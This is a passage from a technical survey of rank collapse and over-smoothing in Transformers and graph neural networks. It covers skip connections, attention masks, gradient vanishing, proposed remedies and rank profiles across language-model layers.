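where $P_h$ is the attention matrix of head $h$, and $W_h$ combines its value and output weights. Where the path takes the skip connection, both are the identity.

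Without skip connections, every path goes through $L$ attention matrices, and adding heads only adds more paths of that length. Skip connections add shorter paths. With them, a network with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 23 trillion paths, including one that skips every layer and leaves the input unchanged, and 144 that pass through a single head. Dong and colleagues suggest that these short paths prevent collapse.

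They prove a weaker result about skip connections, which is that for infinitely many settings of the weights, the residual never shrinks at any depth. Their example sets all value weights to zero, so attention does nothing and the tokens stay distinct. They leave a useful lower bound for working networks as an open problem.

Long paths probably also collapse more slowly in a network with skip connections than one might expect from the theorem. Each layer computes its attention matrix from the full features, so if those features stay varied, the attention rows do too. Differences between tokens along a long path then shrink at the ordinary exponential rate of repeated averaging, without the feedback.

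Dong and colleagues tested which paths matter by training small six-layer networks on three tasks and then predicting from samples of paths of a single length. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8 at memorising random labels, 0.6 at sorting letters and 0.65 at finding which points lie on the outer boundary of a set. Longer paths did little better than guessing. Paths of length zero, which carry no information between tokens, were useless. This is good evidence that short paths account for most of these networks' accuracy, but long paths could still contribute corrections that help only when combined with the short ones.

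The skip connection also limits the effect of a nearly rank-one attention update. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that adding the same vector to every token leaves the variance around their mean unchanged. The tokens' cosine similarity can still rise, as it did for the shifted square in the earlier table.

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that adding attention's output to its input almost always raises the exact rank if it was not already full, so feedforward blocks are not needed to prevent rank collapse. But exact rank can be full even when the tokens are almost identical, so the argument does not show that the effective rank stays high. *Lambda-Skip Connections* aims at a stronger guarantee. It multiplies the skip connection by an adjustable strength and derives a sufficient condition for preventing rank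 collapse in both Transformers and state space models, which process a sequence through a running state instead of attention.

With feedforward blocks, the constant in the theorem becomes $4\beta H\lambda/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $\lambda$ is the blocks' Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a block can stretch the distance between two inputs. In the worked example, $\lambda=2$ raises the constant from 0.5 to 1, and the bound stays at 1 at every depth. A block that stretches more can therefore slow the collapse, but it also makes the network more sensitive to small changes in its input and can make training harder.

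### Removing the skip connections

Dong and colleagues tested these predictions on the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, before and after training. They fed in 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies and measured the residual relative to the size of the features at each layer. Without skip connections, all three models collapsed rapidly, whether or not they kept their feedforward blocks.

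This is a harsh test of the trained feedforward blocks, because removing the skip connections gives them inputs unlike any in their training. Dong and colleagues expect retraining to slow the collapse. In a smaller experiment, they trained a single layer to move two points along circular arcs and then applied it repeatedly to its own output. With attention alone, the points converged more slowly as the hidden dimension grew from 32 to 128, and at 128 they hardly converged. This fits the condition on weights, because wider layers started with a larger $\beta$. Adding either feedforward blocks or skip connections stopped the convergence or slowed it drastically.

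*Force without transmission* (2026) reports that weakening the skip connection, without removing it, caused rank collapse in small Transformers with 9 to 11 million parameters. With the skip connection intact, neither gradually increasing weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) nor using larger initial weights caused collapse. Restoring a weakened skip connection brought the rank back, but the training loss did not return to that of a healthy network.

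### Masks and reachable tokens

Dong and colleagues' proof requires every token to attend to every other, so it doesn't cover the causal masks used in most language models. Building on their earlier work on graph attention networks, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues treat the mask as a directed graph in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024). They show that exponential collapse needs only one central token that all the others attend to, directly or through a chain of tokens. Under a causal mask, this is the first token.

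Let $r$ be the largest number of steps from the central token to any other, and let $\epsilon$ be the smallest attention weight that the mask allows to be nonzero. Without normalisation, the distance of the tokens from their average after $t$ layers is at most

$$C\,(1-\epsilon^r)^{t/r}$$

for some constant $C$. The theorem assumes that every token can attend to itself, that the query and key weights are bounded, and that the product of the value weights is bounded too. The last condition excludes the runaway growth in the two-token example with a value weight of 2.

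Under a causal mask, the collapse is exponential rather than doubly exponential, and a tighter proof would not change that. The first token attends only to itself, while the second divides its attention between the two. As the tokens become similar, that division approaches one half each. If the value weights are the identity, the difference between the tokens then halves at every layer instead of shrinking with the third power. The feedback that makes full attention collapse doubly exponentially therefore cannot have the same effect in a causal language model.

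Local attention increases $r$. If each token attends only to itself and the token before it, information from the first token of a 1,000-token text takes 999 layers to reach the last. The formula suggests that even raising $r$ from 1 to 3 has a large effect. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound then halves about every 2,100 layers instead of about every 7. However, with local attention the network needs more layers to combine distant tokens.

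Attention that focuses on a few tokens makes $\epsilon$ smaller, so the bound also shrinks more slowly. In the first two-token example, multiplying the scores by three reduces the first-layer loss from 24% to 0.5%. Dividing all scores by a larger constant has the opposite effect, because it spreads attention more evenly.

These comparisons between masks are only suggestive, because they compare upper bounds. For example, perfectly uniform attention over 1,000 tokens has $\epsilon=0.001$ and $r=1$, so the theorem guarantees a loss of only 0.1% per layer, but the tokens actually become identical after one layer. Wu and colleagues also show that layer normalisation can change the outcome for some value weights.

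### Collapse over a long context

Even a single layer's attention matrix can be close to rank one if the text is long. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this rank collapse in width, where width is the number of tokens. They study an untrained layer whose $n$ input tokens have length one and are mutually perpendicular. Each row of the attention matrix is then the uniform average plus random noise. The uniform average has rank one because it is the same in every row, while the noise spreads over many directions and is weak in each.

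Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the exponentiated scores divided by their mean. As $n$ grows, the largest singular value of the attention matrix tends to 1, while the second is about

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

For $\sigma=1$ and 1,000 tokens, the second singular value is about 0.06. Nait Saada and colleagues prove that the gap between the largest and second singular values makes the stable rank of $XX^\top$, the matrix of dot products between the layer's output tokens, converge to one.

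The choice of $XX^\top$ matters because its singular values are the squares of those of $X$. With $\sigma=1$, the noise is as large in total as the uniform average, so the stable rank of the attention matrix itself tends to 2 rather than 1. Two output tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, however long the text, so they do not merge even though one direction is much stronger than any other. Nait Saada and colleagues describe the tokens as converging to a single point, but this happens only if $\sigma$ is also close to zero. Common initialization schemes do bring $\sigma$ close to zero, because they make all scores nearly equal.

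Their remedy is to subtract $1/n$ from every attention weight, which is the same as subtracting the average value vector from each token's output. This removes the dominant direction, and the stable rank of $XX^\top$ then grows in proportion to $n$. Ali and colleagues had already used the same subtraction in 2023 and reported better image segmentation. The Differential Transformer, another earlier design, does something similar by subtracting one softmax matrix from another.

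In experiments with untrained networks, the correction prevented collapse in width, with or without layer normalisation and skip connections, but only slowed collapse with depth. Collapse with depth continued even when Nait Saada and colleagues replaced attention with the identity matrix, because the product of random value weights also loses rank. Further large singular values appeared in deeper layers, but removing them by hand hardly improved on the simple correction.

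The remedy also works worst where tokens merge most, because attention there is almost uniform and subtracting the uniform average leaves almost no signal. The theory covers only random weights, so it does not show whether a trained model would benefit. A trained model can also learn scores far from random, which would change the gap.

### Is attention a low-pass filter?

Averaging over tokens keeps what they share and weakens their differences, like the low-pass filters in the graph literature. In 2022, Wang and colleagues proved that repeated self-attention has this effect in the limit, and argued that skip connections and learned weights only delay it. *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!* (Choi, Wi and colleagues, 2023) adopts the same explanation for over-smoothing in Transformers.

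Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, dispute that the outcome is inevitable. They analyse a network that repeats one layer with a skip connection,

$$X'=X+PXH,$$

where $H$ is the product of the value and output weights and, unlike in Dong and colleagues' theorem, the attention matrix $P$ stays fixed. Each combination of an eigenvalue $\lambda_P$ of the attention matrix and an eigenvalue $\lambda_H$ of the weights grows or shrinks by the factor $1+\lambda_H\lambda_P$ per layer. The component that all tokens share has $\lambda_P=1$. All other eigenvalues of $P$ are smaller in size.

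The sign of $\lambda_H$ is therefore decisive. Suppose the differences between tokens have $\lambda_P=0.2$:

| $\lambda_H$ | Factor for the shared component | Factor for the differences | Relative size of the differences after 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.045 times the initial value |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 357 times the initial value |

When an eigenvalue of $H$ is negative, each layer subtracts part of the average from every token, which makes the differences between tokens more prominent. Dovonon and colleagues prove that this happens whenever all eigenvalues of $H$ lie in $[-1, 0)$. If they are all positive, the tokens converge. Without the skip connection, the factor is $\lambda_H\lambda_P$, so the shared component always dominates. Dong and colleagues reach the same conclusion for this case.

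For random weights, the eigenvalues of $H$ are spread roughly evenly around zero. The most positive eigenvalue, paired with $\lambda_P=1$, then gives the largest factor, so an untrained network of this kind smooths. For sharpening to dominate, training has to move the eigenvalues.

A network can avoid over-smoothing and still undergo rank collapse. If one combination of eigenvalues outgrows all the others, the features converge to a rank-one matrix, whether that combination smooths or sharpens them. If it sharpens them, the tokens remain different but all lie on one line. Avoiding rank collapse requires several combinations to grow at exactly the same rate, which is unlikely with learned weights.

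Dovonon and colleagues measured smoothing in trained models and found mixed results. Four image models trained on ImageNet mostly became smoother with depth, though the effective rank of the 12-layer ones stayed fairly high. A small image model trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 became less smooth with depth, and a version of BERT became smoother at some layers and less smooth at others. The researchers also measured how each type of layer changed the ratio of the differences between tokens to the component all tokens share. Attention lowered this ratio by 1.01 in one large image model and raised it by 0.99 in the BERT model, so attention layers in trained networks evidently do not all act as low-pass filters.

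Controlling the sign of the eigenvalues had the predicted effect in the CIFAR-100 model, where attention layers with eigenvalues restricted to [−1, 0] raised the ratio by 0.42 and those restricted to [0, 1] lowered it by 0.12. In a slightly larger model trained on ImageNet, the effects were tiny and opposite to the prediction, at −0.05 and +0.04. Dovonon and colleagues suspect that negative weights in the normalisation layers, which their theory leaves out, reversed the effect. The theory also omits feedforward blocks and describes only the limit of infinite depth.

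So neither side's theorem settles what a practical Transformer does, and *Anti Mode-Collapse in Mean-Field Transformer via Auxiliary Variables* (2026) still describes the question as open. It also shows that, at least in a simplified model, the network can keep tokens apart by reusing at every layer information that stays fixed, such as each token's position.

### Attention variants that slow collapse

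If collapse comes from the averaging step, changing that step should help. Choi and colleagues replace the attention matrix $P$ with a learned combination,

$$w_0I+w_1P+w_KP^K,$$

and approximate the last term to save computation. A pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $w_0+w_1\lambda+w_K\lambda^K$. With $w_0=1$, $w_1=-0.5$ and $w_K=0$, the factors for $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$ are 0.5 and 0.9, the same as in the sharpening case above. The change improved results by 1.63% in image classification and 6.25% in language understanding, but only 0.31% in language modelling. It also lets a layer combine information from chains of tokens, so these gains need not come from less smoothing.

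Reusing attention scores from earlier layers acts more directly on the feedback. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* replaces each layer's scores with a running average,

$$S_\ell=\alpha S_{\ell-1}+(1-\alpha)\frac{Q_\ell K_\ell^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

so attention rows can stay different after the tokens have become similar. The column with unchanging weights in the first table is the extreme case, $\alpha=1$. The paper's upper bound on the residual correspondingly falls exponentially instead of doubly exponentially. The paper then trained small image models without skip connections on CIFAR-10:

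| Layers | Accuracy with standard attention | Accuracy with reused scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.08% | 65.41% |
| 2 | 63.72% | 79.75% |
| 4 | 57.38% | 85.74% |
| 8 | 48.59% | 80.34% |
| 12 | 10.00% | 10.00% |

The advantage grows from 10 points at one layer to 32 at eight, which is consistent with slower collapse. But a single layer has no earlier scores to reuse, so part of the gain must have another cause. At 12 layers, both versions perform at chance. In complete language models with skip connections, the change lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 22.87 to 20.70 for the smallest GPT-2, but only from 14.49 to 14.29 for a small model with the newer LLaMA design.

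Lapenna and Fioresi (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, rescale the attention matrix until its columns as well as its rows sum to one, which prevents a few tokens from receiving most of the attention. This preserved rank better than softmax did. Without skip connections, however, they still derive a doubly exponential bound. The two-token example shows why the rescaling is not enough, since the columns of its softmax matrix already sum to one and each layer still roughly cubes small differences.

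A gate works on the output of attention and leaves the averaging weights alone. In Liu, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers*, each head computes

$$(PXW_V)\odot s(XW_g+b),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $s$ is the sigmoid function, which turns every number into one between 0 and 1. Softmax weights must sum to one, so an ordinary head always adds some average to a token. A gate near zero lets the token pass along the skip connection almost unchanged.

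After 16 layers, the gated network kept 73% of the initial diversity of its node features, compared with 51% for the same network without gates. The gates added about 1% to the number of parameters, and widening the feedforward blocks by the same number of parameters did not improve accuracy as much. Gates can also give different outputs to tokens that receive the same average, because each gate depends on the token's own features. Identical tokens still get identical gates, so gating can slow complete collapse but cannot reverse it.

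## How collapse stops a deep network from training

A network that starts out collapsed could in principle recover by learning weights large enough to keep tokens apart. But collapse shrinks or cancels the gradients that gradient descent would need to find those weights.

### Queries and keys without a gradient

*Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis et al., 2022) showed that the query and key weights lose their gradient first. Token $i$ receives the average $\sum_j P_{ij}v_j$ of the value vectors, where $P_{ij}$ are the attention weights. If all tokens are identical, so are their value vectors, and the average is the same whatever the attention weights. For example, if two tokens both have value 3, attention weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) both give 3. Changing the query and key weights then doesn't change the output, so their gradient is exactly zero.

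The queries and keys can still matter when the tokens have rank one. Tokens with values 2 and 4 also lie on one line, but the same two sets of attention weights give them different averages, 3 and 2.2.

For partial collapse, Noci and colleagues assume uniform attention and random Gaussian tokens with variance 1, where any two tokens have correlation $\rho$. With $n$ tokens of dimension $d$ and attention output $S$, the expected squared gradients are

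$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_Q}\right\|_F^2=\frac{n-1}{n}(1-\rho)^2\,d(n+d),\qquad \mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_V}\right\|_F^2=d^2\big(1+\rho(n-1)\big).$$

The table gives the typical gradient size for 100 tokens, relative to uncorrelated tokens:

| Correlation between tokens | Query gradient | Value gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
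| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.95 |

The value weights thus get a larger gradient while the query and key weights lose theirs. The optimiser Adam can partly compensate, because it divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. Noci and colleagues compared Adam with plain gradient descent on German-to-English translation, using six encoder and six decoder layers. With Post-Norm, Adam reached a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 35.39, and plain gradient descent reached 31.36. Removing the normalisation and weakening the branches raised plain gradient descent's BLEU score to 32.79. Also multiplying the attention scores by a constant, which enlarges the query and key gradients, raised its BLEU score to 35.69.

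This is fairly good evidence that the small gradients hindered training, although the constant also makes the initial attention less uniform. Adam also does not solve the problem at every depth. In deeper Post-Norm networks trained with Adam, the tokens started out more alike and were harder to separate during training.

Skip connections only delay the collapse in this analysis. Uniform attention adds the same vector to every token, which on average doubles the squared size of the tokens' shared component at each layer but leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. If the shared component and the differences start with equal squared sizes, the shared component's squared size is about 1,000 times that of the differences after ten layers. Multiplying each residual branch by $1/\sqrt L$ in a network of $L$ layers limits this growth to a factor of $e$, about 2.7, at any depth.

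*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) extends this work by mapping which starting weights allow a 60-layer BERT to train. Models that started in rank collapse failed to train, as the theory predicted. Models with the opposite problem, in which every query attends to the same few tokens whatever the input, also failed to train.

### How attention pushes a Post-Norm decoder towards collapse

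Noci and colleagues analyze only attention without a causal mask, and only at the start of training. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) follows causal language models through training. It divides the failure into a forward stage, in which attention makes tokens alike, and a backward stage, in which the gradients become too weak for training to separate the tokens again.

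With random weights, a token's attention is spread almost evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. Far into a long text, the average of this prefix is close to the average of the whole text, so attention adds nearly the same vector to most tokens. Let $t$ be the token similarity, and let $s$ be the average factor by which the value and output weights together multiply a token's squared length. If the features have a total squared size of 1, attention raises the shared part from $t$ to $t+st$ and leaves the differences at $1-t$. The similarity therefore rises by

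$$\frac{t+st}{1+st}-t=\frac{s\,t(1-t)}{1+st}.$$

This is the long-text limit of the formula that Wang and colleagues derive. Under their initialisation, each of the two weight matrices divides the squared length by three, so $s=1/9$. At $t=0.5$, one attention step raises the similarity by about 0.026.

The feedforward branch lowers the similarity instead, but by at most about 0.011, and by only about 0.003 at $t=0.5$. Applying the two formulas 48 times raises a similarity of 0.1 to roughly 0.9.

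Like Everett's branch-to-skip ratio, $s$ stays constant under Post-Norm and falls with depth under Pre-Norm, here roughly as $1/\ell$ at layer $\ell$. Under Pre-Norm, similarity therefore rises more slowly in deeper layers.

Wang and colleagues checked the formulas on an untrained 48-layer network with three sizes of initial weights. The predictions had the right sign and roughly the right scale, but differed visibly from the measured values. This is unsurprising because the derivation assumes uniform attention weights and the same correlation between every pair of tokens.

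Wang and colleagues tested the role of prefix averaging more directly by subtracting it from attention. Let $C$ be the matrix that averages over each prefix, so that row $i$ puts weight $1/i$ on each of the first $i$ tokens. Replacing the attention matrix $P$ with $P-\alpha C$ should multiply $s$ by $(1-\alpha)^2$. As they raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, similarity grew less, and at $\alpha=1$ most of the growth was gone. This is much stronger evidence that prefix averaging drives the initial rise than the matching curves are. But they made the change only at initialisation, so the test doesn't show whether subtracting the average would also prevent collapse during training.

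### How growing features block the way back

Token similarity would be only a temporary problem if the early layers received strong gradients. Under Post-Norm, gradients pass back through every normalisation layer. RMSNorm divides a vector $y$ of dimension $d$ by $\|y\|/\sqrt d$, so it also divides the gradient by that factor.

Training tends to lengthen $y$. The output of RMSNorm does not depend on the length of $y$, so the gradient is perpendicular to $y$, and a small step perpendicular to a vector makes it longer. When all tokens are identical, their gradients add up to a step perpendicular to $y$.

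The branch can enlarge the gradient and make up for the loss. If the branch and its skip connection together multiply the gradient's size by $a$, the gradient changes by a factor of at most

$$c=a\,\frac{\sqrt d}{\|y\|}$$

from one normalisation layer to the previous one. A network of 48 blocks has 96 such steps, one for each attention and feedforward branch. If $c=0.9$ at every step, only about 0.004% of the gradient reaches the first layer. Under Pre-Norm, the gradient on the skip connection bypasses this shrinkage.

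To measure these quantities, Wang and colleagues trained 48-layer models with about 180 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. With a peak learning rate of 0.0006, a Post-Norm model trained stably for all 40,000 steps. At 0.0008, the loss and the token similarity of the last layer jumped around step 2,644. The factor $a$ rose at the same time but stayed below 2.5. The features grew enough to outweigh it in most of the layers measured, and $c$ mostly fell below 1, though not for attention in the first layer. Within about ten steps, the gradients of the early layers dropped by orders of magnitude, while those of the later layers changed much less.

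Most of the factors fell below 1 shortly after the jump began, so the weak gradients explain why the model stayed collapsed better than they explain why it collapsed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain what sets off the jump at a particular step. The stable run shows that the initial push towards similarity is not enough to cause a collapse.

### Why a collapsed model predicts only frequencies

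A language model computes its prediction at each position from that position's features. If the features are the same at every position, the predicted probabilities must be the same too, and the best the model can do is match how often each token occurs.

For example, suppose the correct next tokens at four positions are A, A, B and C. The best constant prediction gives A a probability of 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each, for an average loss of 1.04. A model that used the context could bring the loss close to zero. Wang and colleagues prove that when small differences between positions remain, the loss can fall below that of the best constant prediction by at most an amount proportional to those differences.

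The gradient also vanishes at the floor. The errors in the probability of A are −1/2, −1/2, +1/2 and +1/2, which sum to zero, and the errors for B and C also sum to zero. The gradient of a weight matrix is the sum of each position's input multiplied by its error. When the inputs are identical, this equals the shared input multiplied by the sum of the errors, so the gradient is zero even though every prediction is poor.

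In three further runs, with peak learning rates from 0.0012 to 0.0018, the models collapsed at different steps, and their losses then stayed near the floor computed from the training data. Without warm-up (a gradual increase of the learning rate at the start), the loss approached the corresponding floor even when the model trained on a single sequence of 2,048 tokens. A model of this size should easily memorise such a sequence, so the obstacle was not a lack of parameters.

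Wang and colleagues matched the losses more closely with a floor computed from the pooled token counts of many sequences than with a separate floor for each sequence. This suggests that the collapsed models gave nearly the same prediction for every text, so differences between texts had disappeared along with differences between tokens.

### Errors that cancel in graph networks

The position of the normalisation layer matters in graph networks too. *Solving Oversmoothing in GNNs via Nonlocal Message Passing* (Guan and He, 2025) reports that Post-Norm graph networks over-smooth, while Pre-Norm ones avoid this but suffer from the "curse of depth", in which the deeper layers contribute little.

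Graph networks also average the gradients of different nodes during training. Park and Kim (2024), in *Taming Gradient Oversmoothing and Expansion in Graph Neural Networks*, point out that in a network without activation functions, gradients go backward through the same kind of operation that features go forward through, but with each matrix transposed. In trained 128-layer networks, the gradients of different nodes grew exponentially closer together towards the input. However, they measured absolute distances, which also fall when the gradients merely shrink.

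Keriven (2025), in *Backward Oversmoothing*, found an error in their proof, which treats the symmetric normalisation as if it drove all nodes to the same value. Keriven instead uses an averaging matrix $P$ whose rows sum to one, and allows activations. Let $B^{(k)}$ hold each node's error signal at layer $k$, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to $H^{(k)}$, the values before the activation $\sigma$. Then

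$$B^{(k)}=\sigma'(H^{(k)})\odot\Big(P^\top B^{(k+1)}\,(W^{(k+1)})^\top\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W^{(k)}}=\big(PX^{(k-1)}\big)^\top B^{(k)}.$$

Once the features are nearly the same at every node, so is the derivative $\sigma'$, and the backward pass smooths the errors almost as it would in a network without activations. The errors therefore become smooth in the middle layers, which are deep enough for the features to be smooth and far enough from the output for the errors to have been averaged many times.

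In the earlier path of three nodes, $P^\top$ halves errors of (1, 0, −1) at every layer, just as features with that pattern are halved. Errors of (1, 0, 0) instead approach (2/7, 3/7, 2/7), which still sum to 1. Averaging preserves the total error but spreads it over the nodes in fixed proportions, so the early layers no longer receive any information about which node was wrong.

The last layer's inputs are almost identical, so it can do little more than choose one output for all nodes. It can very quickly learn the output that makes their errors cancel, as they do in a language model that predicts token frequencies. If half the nodes have the label +1 and half −1, that output is 0. Once the errors cancel, no layer has much gradient left. Keriven proves that in a deep enough network, training the last layer until its gradient is near zero brings every other layer's gradient close to zero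 too. In an example with centred labels, the loss at such a point is close to half the variance of the labels, the same as for a constant prediction of zero.

This differs from an ordinary vanishing gradient. Keriven constructs a network of any depth in which the errors are perfectly smooth, but every layer has a gradient of size 1 because the total error is not zero. Keriven also constructs a network without averaging in which the last layer has finished training while another layer still has a gradient of size 1.

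The theorem holds only under fairly restrictive conditions. The features must over-smooth in the forward direction, the last layer's input must not be zero, and the derivative of the activation must change smoothly, which rules out ReLU. The weights must also be small. If averaging shrinks differences by a factor $\lambda$ per layer, the largest singular value of any weight matrix cannot exceed about $\lambda^{-0.21}$ for regression or $\lambda^{-0.38}$ for classification. For $\lambda=0.9$, these limits are only 1.02 and 1.04.

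### The case against blaming averaging

*The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have mistaken an ordinary vanishing-gradient problem for a weakness specific to graph networks. Park and co-author Kim had described smoothed gradients a year earlier.

The main experiment removes parts of untrained 128-layer networks and tracks three common measures of over-smoothing. A network without averaging, which treats every node separately, appeared to over-smooth about as fast as the complete network, but the features in both were simply shrinking to zero. Networks with averaging but no activations appeared to over-smooth much more slowly.

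The starting weights explain much of this. Many implementations of graph networks use Glorot initialisation, which roughly preserves the size of features in a layer without an activation. ReLU then removes about half of their squared size in each layer, so only about $2^{-128}$, or $3\times10^{-39}$, of it remains after 128 layers. He initialisation doubles the variance of the weights to make up for ReLU, and the measures decayed much more slowly with it.

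Park and colleagues then trained graph convolutional networks with skip connections and batch normalisation, two standard remedies for vanishing gradients in other networks. Accuracy stayed stable at up to 1,024 layers, and relatively deep networks gave the best results on three of the eight datasets. This is consistent with Park and Kim's earlier experiments, in which skip connections alone made the gradients explode, but limiting the size of the weights kept accuracy fairly steady up to 512 layers. On the Chameleon dataset, the best accuracy rose from 43.75% at 32 layers to 47.04% at 64.

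These results strongly suggest that shrinking signals caused many of the failures attributed to over-smoothing. They also make it more plausible that failed training lowered both effective rank and accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

However, they don't show that averaging is harmless. All three measures in the main experiment depend on the size of the features, so the experiment shows what shrinks features fastest but not what makes nodes alike relative to the size of their features. Skip connections and batch normalisation also do more than preserve gradients, since skip connections carry unaveraged features forward and batch normalisation enlarges whatever differences remain.

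In another experiment, Park and colleagues gave every node the same input features but kept the labels. Graph convolutional networks still reached at least 91.3% of their normal accuracy on all five datasets, and the team concluded that these networks can escape over-smoothing. But identical inputs do not reproduce the over-smoothed state of a graph convolutional network, which is the degree-weighted pattern. The symmetric normalisation turns identical inputs into different features after one layer. On the three-node path, an input of 1 at every node becomes about 0.91, 1.15 and 0.91. Identical features are the over-smoothed state of a graph attention network, and those networks failed the test.

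### What averaging adds to the problem

Averaging has its own effect on gradients, which Arroyo, Gravina and colleagues (2025), in *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs*, calculate for a layer without an activation. The singular values of the layer's Jacobian are the products

$$|\lambda_i|\,\sigma_j,$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the symmetric averaging matrix and $\sigma_j$ the singular values of the weight matrix. No $\lambda_i$ is larger than 1 in absolute value, and most are smaller, so gradients shrink faster than in the same network without averaging. Arroyo and colleagues conclude that graph networks are prone to extreme gradient vanishing after only a few layers.

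Their result is compatible with much of what Park and colleagues found. The largest $\lambda_i$ is exactly 1, so averaging removes the parts of the gradient that distinguish nodes but cannot shrink the part that follows the dominant pattern. Small weights and ReLU can shrink the whole gradient. Arroyo and colleagues' proof that features converge to zero assumes that every layer shrinks all its inputs, which averaging alone does not do.

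An experiment to separate the two explanations should therefore keep the overall size of features and gradients steady and change only the averaging. Keriven came close to this by training deep graph networks alongside networks that were identical except for the averaging step. The networks used LeakyReLU activations, and all weight matrices started near the identity, so neither features nor gradients should vanish at the start. If weights and activations were the whole problem, both kinds of network should train about equally well.

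The graph networks tended to reach small gradients quickly while their loss was still high, and the networks without averaging reached lower losses. This difference was much clearer on some graphs than on others. The table compares it with the theorem's bound on the gradients after the last layer has trained, leaving out constant factors. When the weights do not stretch any direction, the bound for $L$ layers shrinks roughly as $\lambda^{L/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the second-largest eigenvalue on the largest connected part of each graph.

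| Graph | $\lambda$ | Layers | $\lambda^{L/2}$ | Effect of averaging on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, dense | 0.742 | 40 | 0.003 | clear |
| WikiCS | 0.917 | 100 | 0.013 | clear |
| Synthetic, sparse | 0.923 | 100 | 0.018 | clear |
| Cora | 0.971 | 100 | 0.23 | less clear |
| Citeseer | 0.984 | 100 | 0.45 | less clear |
| Pubmed | 0.986 | 100 | 0.49 | less clear |

Averaging can evidently block training even when weights and activations preserve the signal, provided the graph mixes quickly enough. Much of the early evidence for over-smoothing comes from Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, which mix slowly. Shrinking signals probably explain many of the failures on these graphs better than averaging does.

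Keriven's comparison cannot isolate the damage done by smoothed errors, because removing the averaging also preserves the differences between nodes in the forward pass. It also uses a squared-error loss on class numbers, which Keriven found makes the effect stronger, and measures only how well the networks fit their training labels. A more precise test would gradually increase the weight each node gives its neighbours on a single graph, while rescaling the features and gradients to keep their sizes fixed.

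Researchers still disagree about how much better optimisation can help. *A Survey on Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Rusch, Bronstein and Mishra, 2023) argued that preventing over-smoothing is necessary but not sufficient for a useful deep graph network. *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning* (2026) takes the partial success of better training methods as a sign of a more fundamental bottleneck than optimisation. Keriven's trial of skip connections gives some support to this view. With suitably scaled weights, the connections largely prevented smoothing in both directions and avoided the points where all gradients vanish, but the loss still tended to level off at a higher value than in the networks without averaging.

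## When low rank in a trained network is harmful, harmless or useful

A network can train well and still have features of very low rank. In the middle layers of several widely used language models, a single direction accounts for more than 95% of the features' variance, yet the models predict text well. Low rank is harmful when the missing directions held information needed for the task, and we can't tell whether they did from a measure of rank alone.

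### Rank across the layers of a language model

*Layer by Layer* measured the entropy of the squared singular values of each text's token representations. The exponential of this entropy is the version of effective rank that gives small directions little weight. In Pythia, a family of models that predict the next token, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. This dip deepened during training and was deeper in larger models. BERT, whose tokens attend in both directions, kept a high entropy across its layers, and the state space model Mamba had a flatter profile than Pythia.

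In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found the same dip in six models with up to 8 billion parameters, using about 7,500 mathematics problems. Three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters also showed it on a single problem. The compressed layers typically ran from about 20% to 85% of the model's depth.

*Layer by Layer* attributes the dip to next-token training. An image model that predicts one patch after another also showed the dip, while four image models with other training objectives did not. But Mamba also predicts the next token, so the training objective cannot be the whole explanation.

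Other studies report different profiles. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured effective rank over 16 million tokens in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. It rose over roughly the first fifth of the layers and then stayed stable through the middle. Only the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a modest dip of about 80 dimensions. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, *ShiftRAG* (2026) reports that effective rank falls in the late layers, where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw a recovery. In a 36-layer model, *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) found an uneven entropy profile whose pattern changed around layers 7 and 29.

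So there is no standard profile for a healthy language model. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each measure treats a few extreme tokens.

### How one token can hide the others

In many language models, the first token's feature vector becomes very large after a few layers. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the main cause is the feedforward block, which makes this token's activations hundreds or even thousands of times larger than other tokens'.

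Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, all pointing in perpendicular directions. The first has length 1,000 and the others have length 1:

| Measure | All 1,000 tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.001 | 999 |
| Exponential of the entropy of squared singular values | 1.01 | 999 |
| Effective rank | 63 | 999 |

The other 999 tokens are as varied as possible, but two of the three measures indicate a matrix of rank one. Centring hardly helps, because the average row contains only a thousandth of the long token. Effective rank is much less sensitive, which could partly explain why Lombardo and colleagues saw no general dip.

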